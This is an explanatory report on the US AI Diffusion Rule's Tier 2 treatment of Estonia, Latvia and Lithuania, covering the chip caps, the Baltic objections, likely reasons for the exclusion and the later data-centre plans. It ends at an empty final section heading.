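# Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania's objections to Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

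## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and what did Tier 2 status mean for the Baltic states?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export control on the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days in office, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule let 18 foreign partners import these chips almost freely and capped imports by most other countries, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three small EU and NATO members on Russia's border. The cap never restricted anyone in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days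 before companies had to comply, and told its staff not to enforce it.

### From controls on China to a worldwide licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls AI chips out of concern that hostile actors could use the most capable models to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military planning and mass surveillance. Training such a model takes thousands of advanced chips running together for months, and chips, unlike software, have to be physically shipped across borders. In October 2022, BIS therefore began requiring a licence to send them to China. A year later, it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies anywhere in the world that were headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Ordinary Estonian and Lithuanian buyers still needed no such licence.

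Two worries led BIS from there to a licence requirement for every country. One was diversion, in which goods are passed on to a buyer or country that US rules forbid. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in places without controls. The other was quantity. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries, whereas BIS now wanted a say over where anyone built a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the logic as reducing the surplus of chips worldwide so that fewer reach China.

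### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups. The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen the partners for their safeguards against diversion and for an AI industry likely to serve shared security interests. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Belarus, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. All other countries were in the middle group.

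Law firms, think tanks and journalists soon called these groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. The rule does not use the word "tier" but refers to destinations "listed in paragraph (a)" of a supplement. A country was in Tier 2 if it appeared on neither the Tier 1 nor the Tier 3 list. The rule does not single out the Baltic states or explain their position. Ten of the 18 partners belonged to the EU, so the other 17 EU members, including all three Baltic states, were in the same legal category as Yemen.

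### How a chip could reach Tallinn, Riga or Vilnius

BIS measured computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,830. The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some smaller but very dense ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count towards any cap.

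Each Tier 2 country could receive 790,000,000 TPP from 2025 to 2027. Divide that by 15,830 and the result is about 49,900 H100s, hence the figure of 50,000 in most accounts. The same division turns the rule's other limits into chips:

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s | Used up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
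| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 5.064 billion per company per country, by 2027 | 320,000 | No |

Most buyers would have needed only the low-volume exception. A university in Tartu or a hospital in Riga could import up to 1,700 H100s in a calendar year without a licence, provided it certified to the seller that it was within its limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet that accompanied the rule, put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in this category. Each buyer had its own allowance, and the rule did not limit the number of buyers, so ten unrelated Latvian organisations could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year without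 using any of Latvia's cap. However, BIS counted a corporate group as one buyer, so its subsidiaries had to share one allowance. The exporter also had to send the chips directly to their final owner, not through a distributor, which could have been awkward for small buyers who order their servers through resellers.

Anyone who wanted more needed a licence, which was subject to the country cap. The seller had to attach a firm purchase order to the application, and the licence generally lasted one year. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the licensed total for that country reached 790 million TPP and refuse them after that, so licences were in effect first come, first served. The cap was a single allowance for three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more, although chips that broke down or left the country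 no longer counted towards it.

CSIS priced 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion and noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older and slower type. It also warned that the number of chips would fall as they improved, since 790 million TPP equaled only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power would have stayed the same, but it would have shrunk relative to that of the leading developers, who were multiplying theirs.

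A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to a separate list, which was empty when the rule came out. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule contained no procedure for moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1, as Rhodium Group also noted.

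Validated end users, companies that BIS had vetted and approved in advance, could obtain the most chips. A company based in a Tier 2 country could apply for the national version of this status, which covered one country at a time. Its allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s and slightly less than the country cap. It rose each quarter to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these steps to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold the status in the same country, each with its own allowance. BIS confirmed in its online guidance, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that none of their chips counted toward the country cap.

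The import cap for each Tier 2 country was 50,000 chips. Some early press reports gave it as 320,000, but that was the limit for one approved company in one country.

To be approved, a company had to remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, vet its staff, submit to a yearly outside audit and give BIS a list of its customers. Its server halls could not have windows. It also had to show how it could prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The rule was inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. One passage said that Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a company, while another made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, no Baltic company could have used this route until its government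 had made such an arrangement.

Baltic companies could rent chips instead of importing them. A Lithuanian start-up could keep using AI models over the internet, or run them on rented chips in Germany, because the rule placed no new restriction on either. Rhodium Group saw approved Tier 1 cloud companies as a way round the country cap. The main restriction on rented chips was that a Baltic company needed US permission to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold was about double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule. BIS would also by default refuse a Baltic company the weights of such a model (the trained numbers that make it work), unless the developer had published them or an equally capable open model existed.

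### Two provisions that reached beyond the cap

Tier 2 status also applied to a company's offices abroad. The exemption for Tier 1 countries applied only if the buyer's location, its headquarters and its ultimate parent company's headquarters were all in Tier 1 countries. An Estonian company's office in Helsinki therefore did not qualify, even though Finland was in Tier 1.

An Estonian company ordering 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Finland would have needed its supplier to apply to BIS for a licence and wait, because the order comes to about 79 million TPP, three times the low-volume limit. A Finnish company placing the same order would have needed no licence, only a signed one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on. The Estonian company's application would probably have succeeded. The law firms Covington and Perkins Coie both read the rule as presuming approval for any chip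 bound for a Tier 1 country unless the buyer's headquarters or parent is in Tier 3. The rule is less clear than their reading suggests, because another paragraph applies the country caps to companies headquartered outside Tier 1, without an exception for their data centres in Tier 1. At best, the Estonian company would have faced extra paperwork and delay. If it had built in Tallinn instead, the chips would have used up a tenth of Estonia's cap.

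The other provision covered investment in Tier 2 countries by companies from the United States or one of the 18 partners. Such a company could apply for universal validated status, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

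An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could have installed up to 35,000 (7%) in Lithuania, none of which would have counted toward Lithuania's cap. But it could have installed no more than 125,000 across all Tier 2 countries, so a Lithuanian site would have competed for that allowance with sites in Malaysia or the Gulf. The 7% limit was generous for the largest companies. One with a million H100s could have put 70,000 in Lithuania, more than the country's entire cap. A specialist cloud company with 60,000 could have installed only 4,200 there, too few to make Lithuania its main base.

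A Western company could avoid the 7% limit by applying for national validated status in Lithuania, which carried the 320,000 ceiling, or for an ordinary licence. On Covington's reading, BIS would apply a presumption of approval to the licence application because the company came from a Tier 1 country. But BIS's guidance counted every chip licensed to a company without validated status against the host country's cap, so a foreign investor could have used up the allowance that Lithuanian companies depended on.

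### The timetable

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions for data centres, but those ready to use the new exceptions could do so immediately. BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which lets a US agency put a regulation into force and revise it afterwards, and set 15 May as the deadline for public comments. Governments that disliked their place in the rule therefore had four months to argue for a change, nearly all of that time under Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January.

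## What did the three governments say, and on what grounds?

The US administration announced the rule on Monday, 13 January 2025, and all three governments objected that week, before the comment period ended. Lithuania objected on Wednesday and Estonia on Thursday, and by Friday Latvia had joined them in a statement from the three foreign ministers.

### The week of 13 January

Lithuania first responded with more self-examination than protest. Lukas Savickas, the economy and innovation minister, said on Wednesday that the position of Lithuania's strategic partners surprised him. *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025), a report by the public broadcaster LRT, quotes him asking where the country had "made mistakes in recent years" that kept it out of the group trusted with advanced technology. He planned to ask the US ambassador the next day, and said Lithuania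 had to fix whatever it could. Other politicians in Vilnius were already arguing about who was to blame.

President Gitanas Nausėda made a different argument on Thursday. LRT's *US should not divide EU on AI chip exports* (2025) reports that he said the EU should be indivisible on the matter because its members share the same principles and firmly support sanctions against Russia and action against those who evade them. He probably mentioned evasion deliberately, since the Lithuanian press had begun to suggest that Lithuania was left out of Tier 1 because of re-exports to Russia. Nausėda also called Lithuania a reliable friend of the United States and said he expected consultations to continue and hoped the decision was not final.

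Estonia's leaders were angrier. At a government press briefing on Thursday, Prime Minister Kristen Michal called the division of Europe "neither reasonable nor acceptable". According to The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (2025), Michal complained that "someone in the US administration" had put some of NATO's biggest contributors on the second list, and cited the region's good relations with Washington, including the exchange of security information. He had already spoken to the responsible European commissioner and expected the Commission to pass the message on.

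Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna had gone further earlier the same day. AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025) quotes his X post calling the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful". In a longer statement, he blamed the Biden administration by name and said the restrictions directly affected AI projects that Estonia was running or planning and would also hurt the United States. He said Estonia was in touch with both Washington and the Commission to have "this error" rectified as soon as possible. Savickas, by contrast, had asked what Lithuania had done wrong.

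Latvia said less publicly than Estonia or Lithuania. The Baltic Times' *Latvia joins Baltic concerns over US decision to restrict AI chip exports* (2025) quotes no Latvian minister. It cites only the joint statement on the Latvian foreign ministry's website, and mentions exasperation only among Lithuanian and Estonian officials. Four months later, the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) described the US curbs on Nvidia chips, without complaint, as a way to prevent re-export to third countries. It presented the EU's own tightening of export controls, which Latvia supported, as a way to build transatlantic trust.

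### Three sentences from three foreign ministers

The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* is three sentences long. The ministers say they are concerned that the US administration excluded "several countries" from "Paragraph (a) to Supplement No.5 to Part 740" of the rule. They warn that this risks creating "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and undermining their national AI ecosystems. They offer to work with the European Commission and the US administration to address their concerns.

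The ministers cited paragraph (a), which lists the Tier 1 countries, so they were objecting to who was on the list. They did not object to the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps or sorting countries into groups. They were plainly not speaking for all of the roughly 120 countries in the middle group. Given the reference to the single market, "several countries" most likely meant the 17 EU members that the list left out. On this reading, they wanted a small amendment adding more countries to paragraph (a).

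The ministers also did not pursue the remedy that the rule already offered. Paragraph (b) was an empty list for governments that gave security assurances, and a place on it could have doubled a country's cap. But it would not have given Estonian companies the exemption that Finnish companies had, and the EU would have remained split. The ministers did not explain their choice, but it suggests that they cared more about their countries' status than about the number of chips.

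The joint statement is much milder than anything from Tallinn that week. Although Tsahkna was one of the three ministers behind it, it does not use the words "unacceptable" or "error", set a deadline or ask Washington to withdraw the rule. This may be partly because three governments had to agree on it, and Latvia had shown no desire for a confrontation. The timing probably mattered too. Donald Trump was to take office the following Monday, and the offer to work with "the U.S. administration" named no president, so it would also apply to his administration.

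It is more surprising that the joint statement does not mention NATO, since Michal and Tsahkna had both complained about the treatment of allies. Its case rests instead on the EU's market and on national AI development. This had a practical advantage, because the Commission could take up a complaint about the single market but has no standing to speak for NATO. The Commission had already protested on its own account, as *Brussels addresses Trump* (De La Feld, 2025) reported on 14 January.

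### Four objections

Between them, the Baltic leaders argued that the rule divided the single market, ranked NATO allies, held back AI development at home and damaged the United States. Only Tsahkna made all four arguments. The argument about AI development depends on how many chips the three countries were ever likely to need, and Estonian computer scientists were disagreeing about that within days.

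Tsahkna did not spell out how the rule would hurt the United States. He came nearest when he said that a united EU could more easily join Washington in countering untrustworthy technologies. Others were more explicit about the political harm. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a Brussels association of technology companies, warned of tension in the transatlantic partnership, and PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, predicted that US digital diplomacy would lose credibility in the EU.

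The argument is harder to sustain on commercial grounds. Jaan Raik, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, suggested in ERR News' *Computer scientists* that Estonia might have to look to Taiwan instead of the United States if Trump kept the restrictions. But the rule also covered advanced chips that factories abroad made with American technology, wherever they were going, so a customer who wanted the best chips could not have avoided the rule by buying from Taiwan. The United States was therefore more likely to lose goodwill than sales.

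### Did the rule divide the single market?

EU governments may not put customs duties or quotas on goods that move between member states, so a seller in Helsinki can ship a server to Tallinn as easily as to a buyer elsewhere in Finland. US export controls, however, still apply to a product after it has left the United States. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for exports, for transfers within a single country and for re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, such as from Helsinki to Tallinn.

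Suppose a German company had bought 2,000 H100s and later wanted to sell 500 of them. To buy them without a licence, it would have signed the rule's certificate for Tier 1 buyers. The text is in the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, and it commits the buyer not to pass the chips, without US permission, to any company located or headquartered outside the Tier 1 countries. The German company could have sold the 500 chips to a French customer under the same exemption, but it would have needed separate US authorisation to sell them to a Lithuanian one. The low-volume exception might have provided that authorisation, since 500 chips is under the limit and the exception covered re-exports, but not if the seller was a distributor.

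The restriction also applied to transfers within a single country. If the Lithuanian customer had wanted the chips delivered to an office in Berlin, the German company would still have needed permission, because the buyer's headquarters were in Vilnius. The low-volume exception did not cover transfers within a country, so a company in Tallinn would also have needed a US licence to sell ten used H100s to another company in the city, while two Finnish companies in Helsinki could have made the same deal on the basis of the certificate.

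The ministers had a point, and others soon made it too. Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, noted that the rule did not treat Europe as a single market. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the Parliament told the Commission in February that the rule posed a significant challenge to the market's functioning. The rule could also have steered investment towards Finland. Jaak Vilo, a computer scientist at the University of Tartu, told ERR News that Finland already attracted large data centres with its cheap hydroelectric power and cold air. An unrestricted supply of chips would have added to an advantage that Estonia was already struggling to match.

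The argument has limits, though, because EU law on the free movement of goods binds EU governments, and the United States had never promised to treat the 27 countries as one. The ministers' phrase "artificial divisions" describes the rule's effect, and they did not accuse Washington of breaking any law. The effect would not have reached far beyond the chips themselves, since Baltic companies could still have rented computing power elsewhere in the EU.

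The single market also gave BIS a reason to restrict resale within the EU. If Finnish buyers could have passed chips on freely to the rest of the EU, Finland's place on the list would have given all 27 members access, whatever BIS thought of their export controls. BIS, which was judging governments one at a time, could either admit the whole EU or restrict resale within it, and it chose to restrict resale. The Baltic argument is in effect a case for admitting every EU member, so its strength depends on whether the weakest export controls in the EU were good enough, which the ministers do not address in their three sentences.

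### Did it rank NATO allies?

The United States had 31 NATO allies in January 2025. Tier 1 included 12 of them: Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and nine EU members. The other 19 were not in Tier 1. Tier 1 also included a tenth EU member, Ireland, which is militarily neutral and has never belonged to NATO.

The make-up of the 19 NATO members in Tier 2 made the decision look worse to the Estonian government. They included every former communist state in the alliance, along with Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg, Portugal and Turkey. Of the 16 countries that have joined NATO since the end of the Cold War, only Finland and Sweden, the two most recent, were in Tier 1. Michal's remark about NATO's biggest contributors is not true of total spending, where Germany and the United Kingdom are far ahead, but Poland and the Baltic states were all near the top for defence spending as a share of GDP. *Trump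 Should Support European AI Allies*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, also said that the rule seemed to overlook how closely these countries were aligned with the United States.

BIS could reply that it never claimed to assign tiers by alliance membership. A loyal ally can still fall short on either of the agency's two criteria, safeguards against diversion and a suitable AI industry. BIS had also considered allies specifically. It wrote in the rule's preamble that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the destination was "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system". On that view, an export-control official can infer little from a country's NATO membership about whether a reseller in Riga checks its customers.

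The rule also did not signal a wider American retreat from the Baltic. On 16 January, the same day he criticised the chip restrictions, Tsahkna called it "very welcome" that the US had decided to work more closely with the Nordic and Baltic countries on protecting critical infrastructure, including undersea cables (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Comment by Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna*, 2025). Military cooperation continued, and Estonia did not make it conditional on access to chips.

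The reply answers the charge that BIS misjudged who America's allies were, but it does less to address Vilo's complaint that the rule, whatever its criteria, created a list of less trusted countries within NATO. By naming the countries it considered low-risk, the US also showed that it trusted the others less. Vilo wanted controls to distinguish between acceptable and dubious activities instead of between countries, and pointed out that London and Finland had also attracted people loyal to Russia or China. The rule partly allowed for this, since BIS could vet an individual Estonian company and approve it as a validated end user. But that company would have had to prove itself first, while a Finnish competitor could start from a presumption of trust. Because BIS published no assessment of individual countries, Savickas could not tell from the rule which of the two criteria Lithuania had failed.

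## Why were the Baltic states left off the list, and would the cap have hurt them?

No US official appears to have publicly explained why Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were not among the 18 partners. The rule's preamble gives only general criteria, with no thresholds. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the governments of the 18 had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and that each place had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. When BIS repeats the list later to explain its controls on model weights, it says instead that the ecosystem should encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits".

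### Export controls on paper

The criterion on diversion is the easier one to check, and on paper the Baltic states met it about as well as several countries on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lithuania Export Control Information* records that Lithuania belongs to three of the four main international groups through which governments coordinate export controls, all except the Missile Technology Control Regime. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) notes that Taiwan, which was in Tier 1, is not an official member of any of the four, although it copies their lists into its own.

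National export controls do not fully explain the split between EU members in Tier 1 and Tier 2 either. Allen and Goldston explain that the EU cannot make its members follow US restrictions on AI chips, but Article 9 of its regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) lets each member control extra items for reasons of public security. They name five countries that had recently done so: the Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Italy. BIS may have been rewarding these countries, since all five were in Tier 1, but Allen and Goldston do not name the other five EU members in that tier, and Lithuania had its own national control list, aimed mainly at Russia. Article 10 also allows a member to require licences for items that another member has listed, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

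Another optional power lets a government require authorisation for goods that are not on any list when an exporter only has grounds to suspect a dangerous use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Latvia and Lithuania had adopted it by May 2026, but Estonia, Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands had not. The table dates from more than a year after the rule, so it is only indirect evidence of what BIS saw in January 2025, but it does not support the idea that Baltic law was unusually weak.

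Allen and Goldston stress that legal powers do little unless a government has the capacity and the will to enforce them. The Baltic states were vulnerable on enforcement.

### Re-exports to Russia

Lithuanian experts suggested within days that BIS had left the Baltic states out because sanctioned goods were reaching Russia through them. The Baltic Times reported that the experts "assume" this, and it is still conjecture about BIS's motives. The evidence for the re-exports themselves is much stronger.

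Estonia's exports to Kazakhstan rose sevenfold in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Dron.media's *Contrary to sanctions*. Its exports to Kyrgyzstan rose from €283,000 in 2021 to €15.5 million in 2022, about 55 times as much. Exports from Latvia and Lithuania jumped similarly, and companies could not legally send many of the goods directly to Russia. In the method described by RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions*, a Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders Western goods, the seller ships them through Russia or Belarus, and a Russian customer collects them before they reach Central Asia.

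Some of the companies involved were Baltic. CEPA's *Central Asian Whack-a-Mole* reports that the United States had sanctioned Elmec Trade, an Estonia-based company, for shipping American-made electronics to Russia. RFE/RL found customs records showing that ITC, a large Russian electronics company, had used an affiliated logistics firm in Latvia to send dual-use technology through a Kazakh company that ITC had founded.

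Baltic officials acknowledged the problem. Baiba Braže, Latvia's foreign minister, told Politico that EU countries, especially the Baltic states, were struggling to enforce sanctions and export controls, according to Kharon's *Lax EU Sanctions Enforcement Allows Millions in Sensitive Goods to Flow*. Latvia had too few staff to handle the volume of goods at its border. The Lithuanian Government's *Strengthening national control measures* says Lithuania changed its control list after seeing export trends that pointed to possible evasion.

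The same record shows that Lithuania was acting on the problem. Aušrinė Armonaitė, economy minister before Lukas Savickas, said in L24's *More potentially dual-use items to be banned from export from Lithuania* that the government had restricted exports to Central Asia through Russia and Belarus and was adding goods to the list. Lithuania also temporarily banned the transit to Russia and Belarus of 57 categories of goods, mostly containing microelectronics and semiconductor components, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. CEPA argued in January 2025 that Poland and the Baltic states had committed to preventing diversion and deserved a place in Tier 1.

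A more serious weakness of the re-export explanation is that Tier 1 countries had the same problem. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* tracked exports from seven countries to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Georgia and Armenia, and found that they began to rise sharply as soon as Russia invaded Ukraine and Western controls came in. The seven included Lithuania and Poland, but also Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were all in Tier 1. RFE/RL's description of the route names Finland, another Tier 1 country, alongside Poland and the Baltic states. Portugal and Luxembourg were in Tier 2 although they are nowhere near the route.

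These cases also concern electronic parts and other dual-use goods bound for Russia, whereas the diversion that BIS cited in its preamble was of chips to Chinese companies. The closest thing to Baltic evidence about AI chips comes from Rėdas Šimelis of 3RTechnology, Lithuania's largest importer of Nvidia products. *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?* (Deveikis, 2025) quotes him saying that about once a week he gets a message asking for 100 GPUs at €25,000 each. One such order would be worth €2.5 million, while his company's entire turnover in 2024 was about €3 million. Šimelis said he was very cautious about these requests because the company had promised Nvidia to check its buyers, and he did not rule out that Washington wanted to stop evasion through Lithuania. If the requests were attempts at diversion, they show why BIS might have worried about small Baltic resellers,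 although Šimelis's caution was what BIS would have wanted from them.

### Small markets, China and American self-interest

Simonas Černiauskas, who heads the Lithuanian technology association Infobalt, told LRT that Lithuania's small market might be the reason. This is also a guess, though it fits the second criterion, since a small country has fewer companies that could use advanced AI. Market size cannot be the whole reason, because New Zealand and Ireland were in Tier 1 despite being small, and Poland was in Tier 2 despite being large. Israel and Singapore were also in Tier 2, although their technology industries are far stronger than their size would suggest.

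The argument about China was largely a domestic Lithuanian one. In 2021 Lithuania had let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name, and China retaliated against Lithuanian trade. Juozas Olekas, the Social Democratic deputy speaker of parliament, said the exclusion showed that the "loud and verbally aggressive rhetoric" of the former foreign minister, Gabrielius Landsbergis, had failed. Olekas was criticising a political opponent and offered no evidence that Washington had objected to the policy. Tomas Janeliūnas, a political analyst, said, more modestly, that being "anti-Chinese" and working with Taiwan did not seem to have earned Lithuania any credit. He is probably right, but the policy does not seem to have hurt Lithuania either, since Estonia and Latvia had no comparable quarrel with Beijing and ended up in the same tier.

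Others thought the United States was protecting its economic lead. Jaan Raik, the Tallinn computer scientist, told ERR News that, intentionally or not, Washington seemed to want to hold back Europe's ambitions in chips and AI, and compared this with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. BIS said openly that it wanted to preserve US technological leadership, and it required American companies with universal validated status to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But a plan to hold Europe back would be unlikely to have exempted Germany, France and the Netherlands, which are more serious competitors than the Baltic states.

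Justinas Mickus, an analyst at STRATA, the Lithuanian government's strategic analysis centre, gave an explanation that fits the list better. He wrote that the United States was consolidating its partnerships with the two regions that anchor its technology supply chains, Western Europe and East Asia, and keeping breakthrough technology from spreading much further. He treated Australia and New Zealand as exceptions, included because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Allen and Goldston do not discuss the tiers, but they lend this explanation some support. They say that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control chokepoints in the production of chips and AI, and that US controls on China cannot succeed without such allies. All five were in Tier 1, and the Baltic states control no comparable chokepoint.

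No official source has confirmed any of these explanations. As PISM noted, BIS left out every country that has joined the EU since 2004, whatever its size, location or policy on China. BIS therefore probably did not make a separate decision about the Baltic states. It more likely started with the countries whose industries or cooperation it valued most and stopped before it reached Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The re-exports would then have been a reason not to make an exception for them.

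### How far away was the cap?

In January 2025 the cap far exceeded what Baltic buyers were purchasing. Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, said in ERR News' *TalTech professor* that Estonia could easily import around 30,000 chips at about €30,000 each, or €900 million in total. At that price, the full cap of 50,000 chips would have cost €1.5 billion, 500 times 3RTechnology's annual turnover. Tammet called it "completely unrealistic" that Estonia would reach the limit.

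Lithuanian importers agreed. Šimelis said his company would not be affected "in any way" and doubted that Lithuania would invest €100 million in GPUs, at least for now. Černiauskas said the cap was certainly higher than expected demand, which he thought would come from universities building supercomputers, government data centres and a few large companies.

Both men may have been thinking of the wrong limit. Šimelis believed the restrictions began at about €90 million of imports, which would buy 3,000 chips at Tammet's price and matches none of the rule's thresholds. The article that quotes them both repeats the mistaken figure of 320,000 chips for Lithuania's quota. Their conclusion still holds, because even the true cap was enormous compared with a market whose leading importer turned over €3 million. Poland, with several times the population of the three Baltic states together, had only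 about 5,000 advanced GPUs installed.

### Harms that did not depend on the cap

Even Raik, the most alarmed of the Estonian scientists, conceded that the country was unlikely to reach its quota soon. He and Jaak Vilo worried mostly that Tier 2 status would harm Estonia's prospects. Raik expected AI investors to hesitate before putting money into a restricted country. "Things will simply stop happening", he said. A commentary in Business & Finance similarly argued that second-tier status threatened the economic future of all of Central and Eastern Europe.

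Raik gave no figures, but investors would have had reasons to hesitate. BIS set country caps only through 2027 and planned to review later allocations every year, while a data centre takes longer than that to earn back its cost. Several projects might also have competed for the same cap. Investors could have avoided both problems by building in Finland.

Vilo and Raik agreed that nobody would build an AI data centre in Estonia under these conditions. The cap was part of the reason, since one large site could have used much of it, and so was the need for licences or validated status. Tier 1 status would have removed only one of Finland's advantages over Estonia. Finland also had the cheap power and cold air that Vilo had pointed to, and Tammet noted that it already had Europe's largest AI training cluster.

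Vilo also feared for Estonian technology companies, including Bolt and Wise, and for the growing defence and drone industries. For them, the headquarters test mattered far more than the cap. Bolt, a ride-hailing company, is based in Tallinn, so it would have faced Tier 2 restrictions even at a data centre in Germany or Finland. Wise, a money-transfer company with Estonian founders, had its headquarters in London, so it could have bought chips freely for a British site and would have faced restrictions only on chips it installed in Estonia or another Tier 2 country.

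The cap would probably have had little effect on either company. Each could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about €51 million, without a licence, and rented more from a cloud provider. A young company that wanted to train large models on its own hardware would have had more to lose, because it would have outgrown that allowance while a Finnish rival had no limit.

### What the Baltic states have planned since

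Tammet and the importers had estimated what Estonians and Lithuanians would buy, but the first large project came from a foreign company. In August 2026, Xinhua's *L'Estonie accueillera la première usine d'IA des pays baltes de grande envergue*, citing Estonia's public broadcaster, reported that the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius would open the region's first large-scale AI data centre near Tallinn at the end of the year, with an initial capacity of 22 megawatts.

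The share of Estonia's cap this would have used depends on the chips. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 22 megawatts could run almost 16,000 of them, just under a third of the cap. Nvidia's newer GB300s need perhaps 2.2 kilowatts each, so the same site could hold about 10,000. But because each GB300 is almost four times as powerful as an H100, the cap allowed only about 13,000. On these rough figures, a single data centre could have taken three-quarters of Estonia's three-year allowance. Less than two years after Tammet spoke, Estonia would have been close to a limit he had thought unrealistic to reach.

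The cap would not necessarily have stopped Nebius. As a Dutch company, it could have applied for validated status, which would have kept its chips out of Estonia's total, and even 10,000 GB300s are well below the ceiling for one approved company. Without that approval, its chips would have used up most of Estonia's cap. The project does not disprove what Vilo and Raik predicted, because the United States had stopped enforcing the rule long before Nebius announced the project. Nebius is also building large sites in Finland and France, so Estonia did not have to take the investment from Finland.

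The three countries are now pursuing larger plans through the EU's AI gigafactory programme. The European Commission originally described a gigafactory as a site with around 100,000 advanced chips. Lithuania is bidding jointly with Poland, and its economy minister, Edvinas Grikšas, signed a procurement agreement for the project on 7 July 2026, according to ELTA's *Lietuva ir Lenkija kartu kuria Europos dirbtinio intelekto gigagamyklą*. Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton have formed a consortium for a separate bid, which would spread the computing power across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia.

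Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Tier 1 owner could have filled the Finnish and Swedish sites in that second project without a licence, but an eighth of the 100,000 chips, if they were GB300s, would have nearly used up the cap of either Estonia or Latvia. Both projects are still only bids, though, and a winner would probably install most of its chips after 2027, beyond the period the cap covered.

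## How did the excluded EU states lobby, and how did the rule end?

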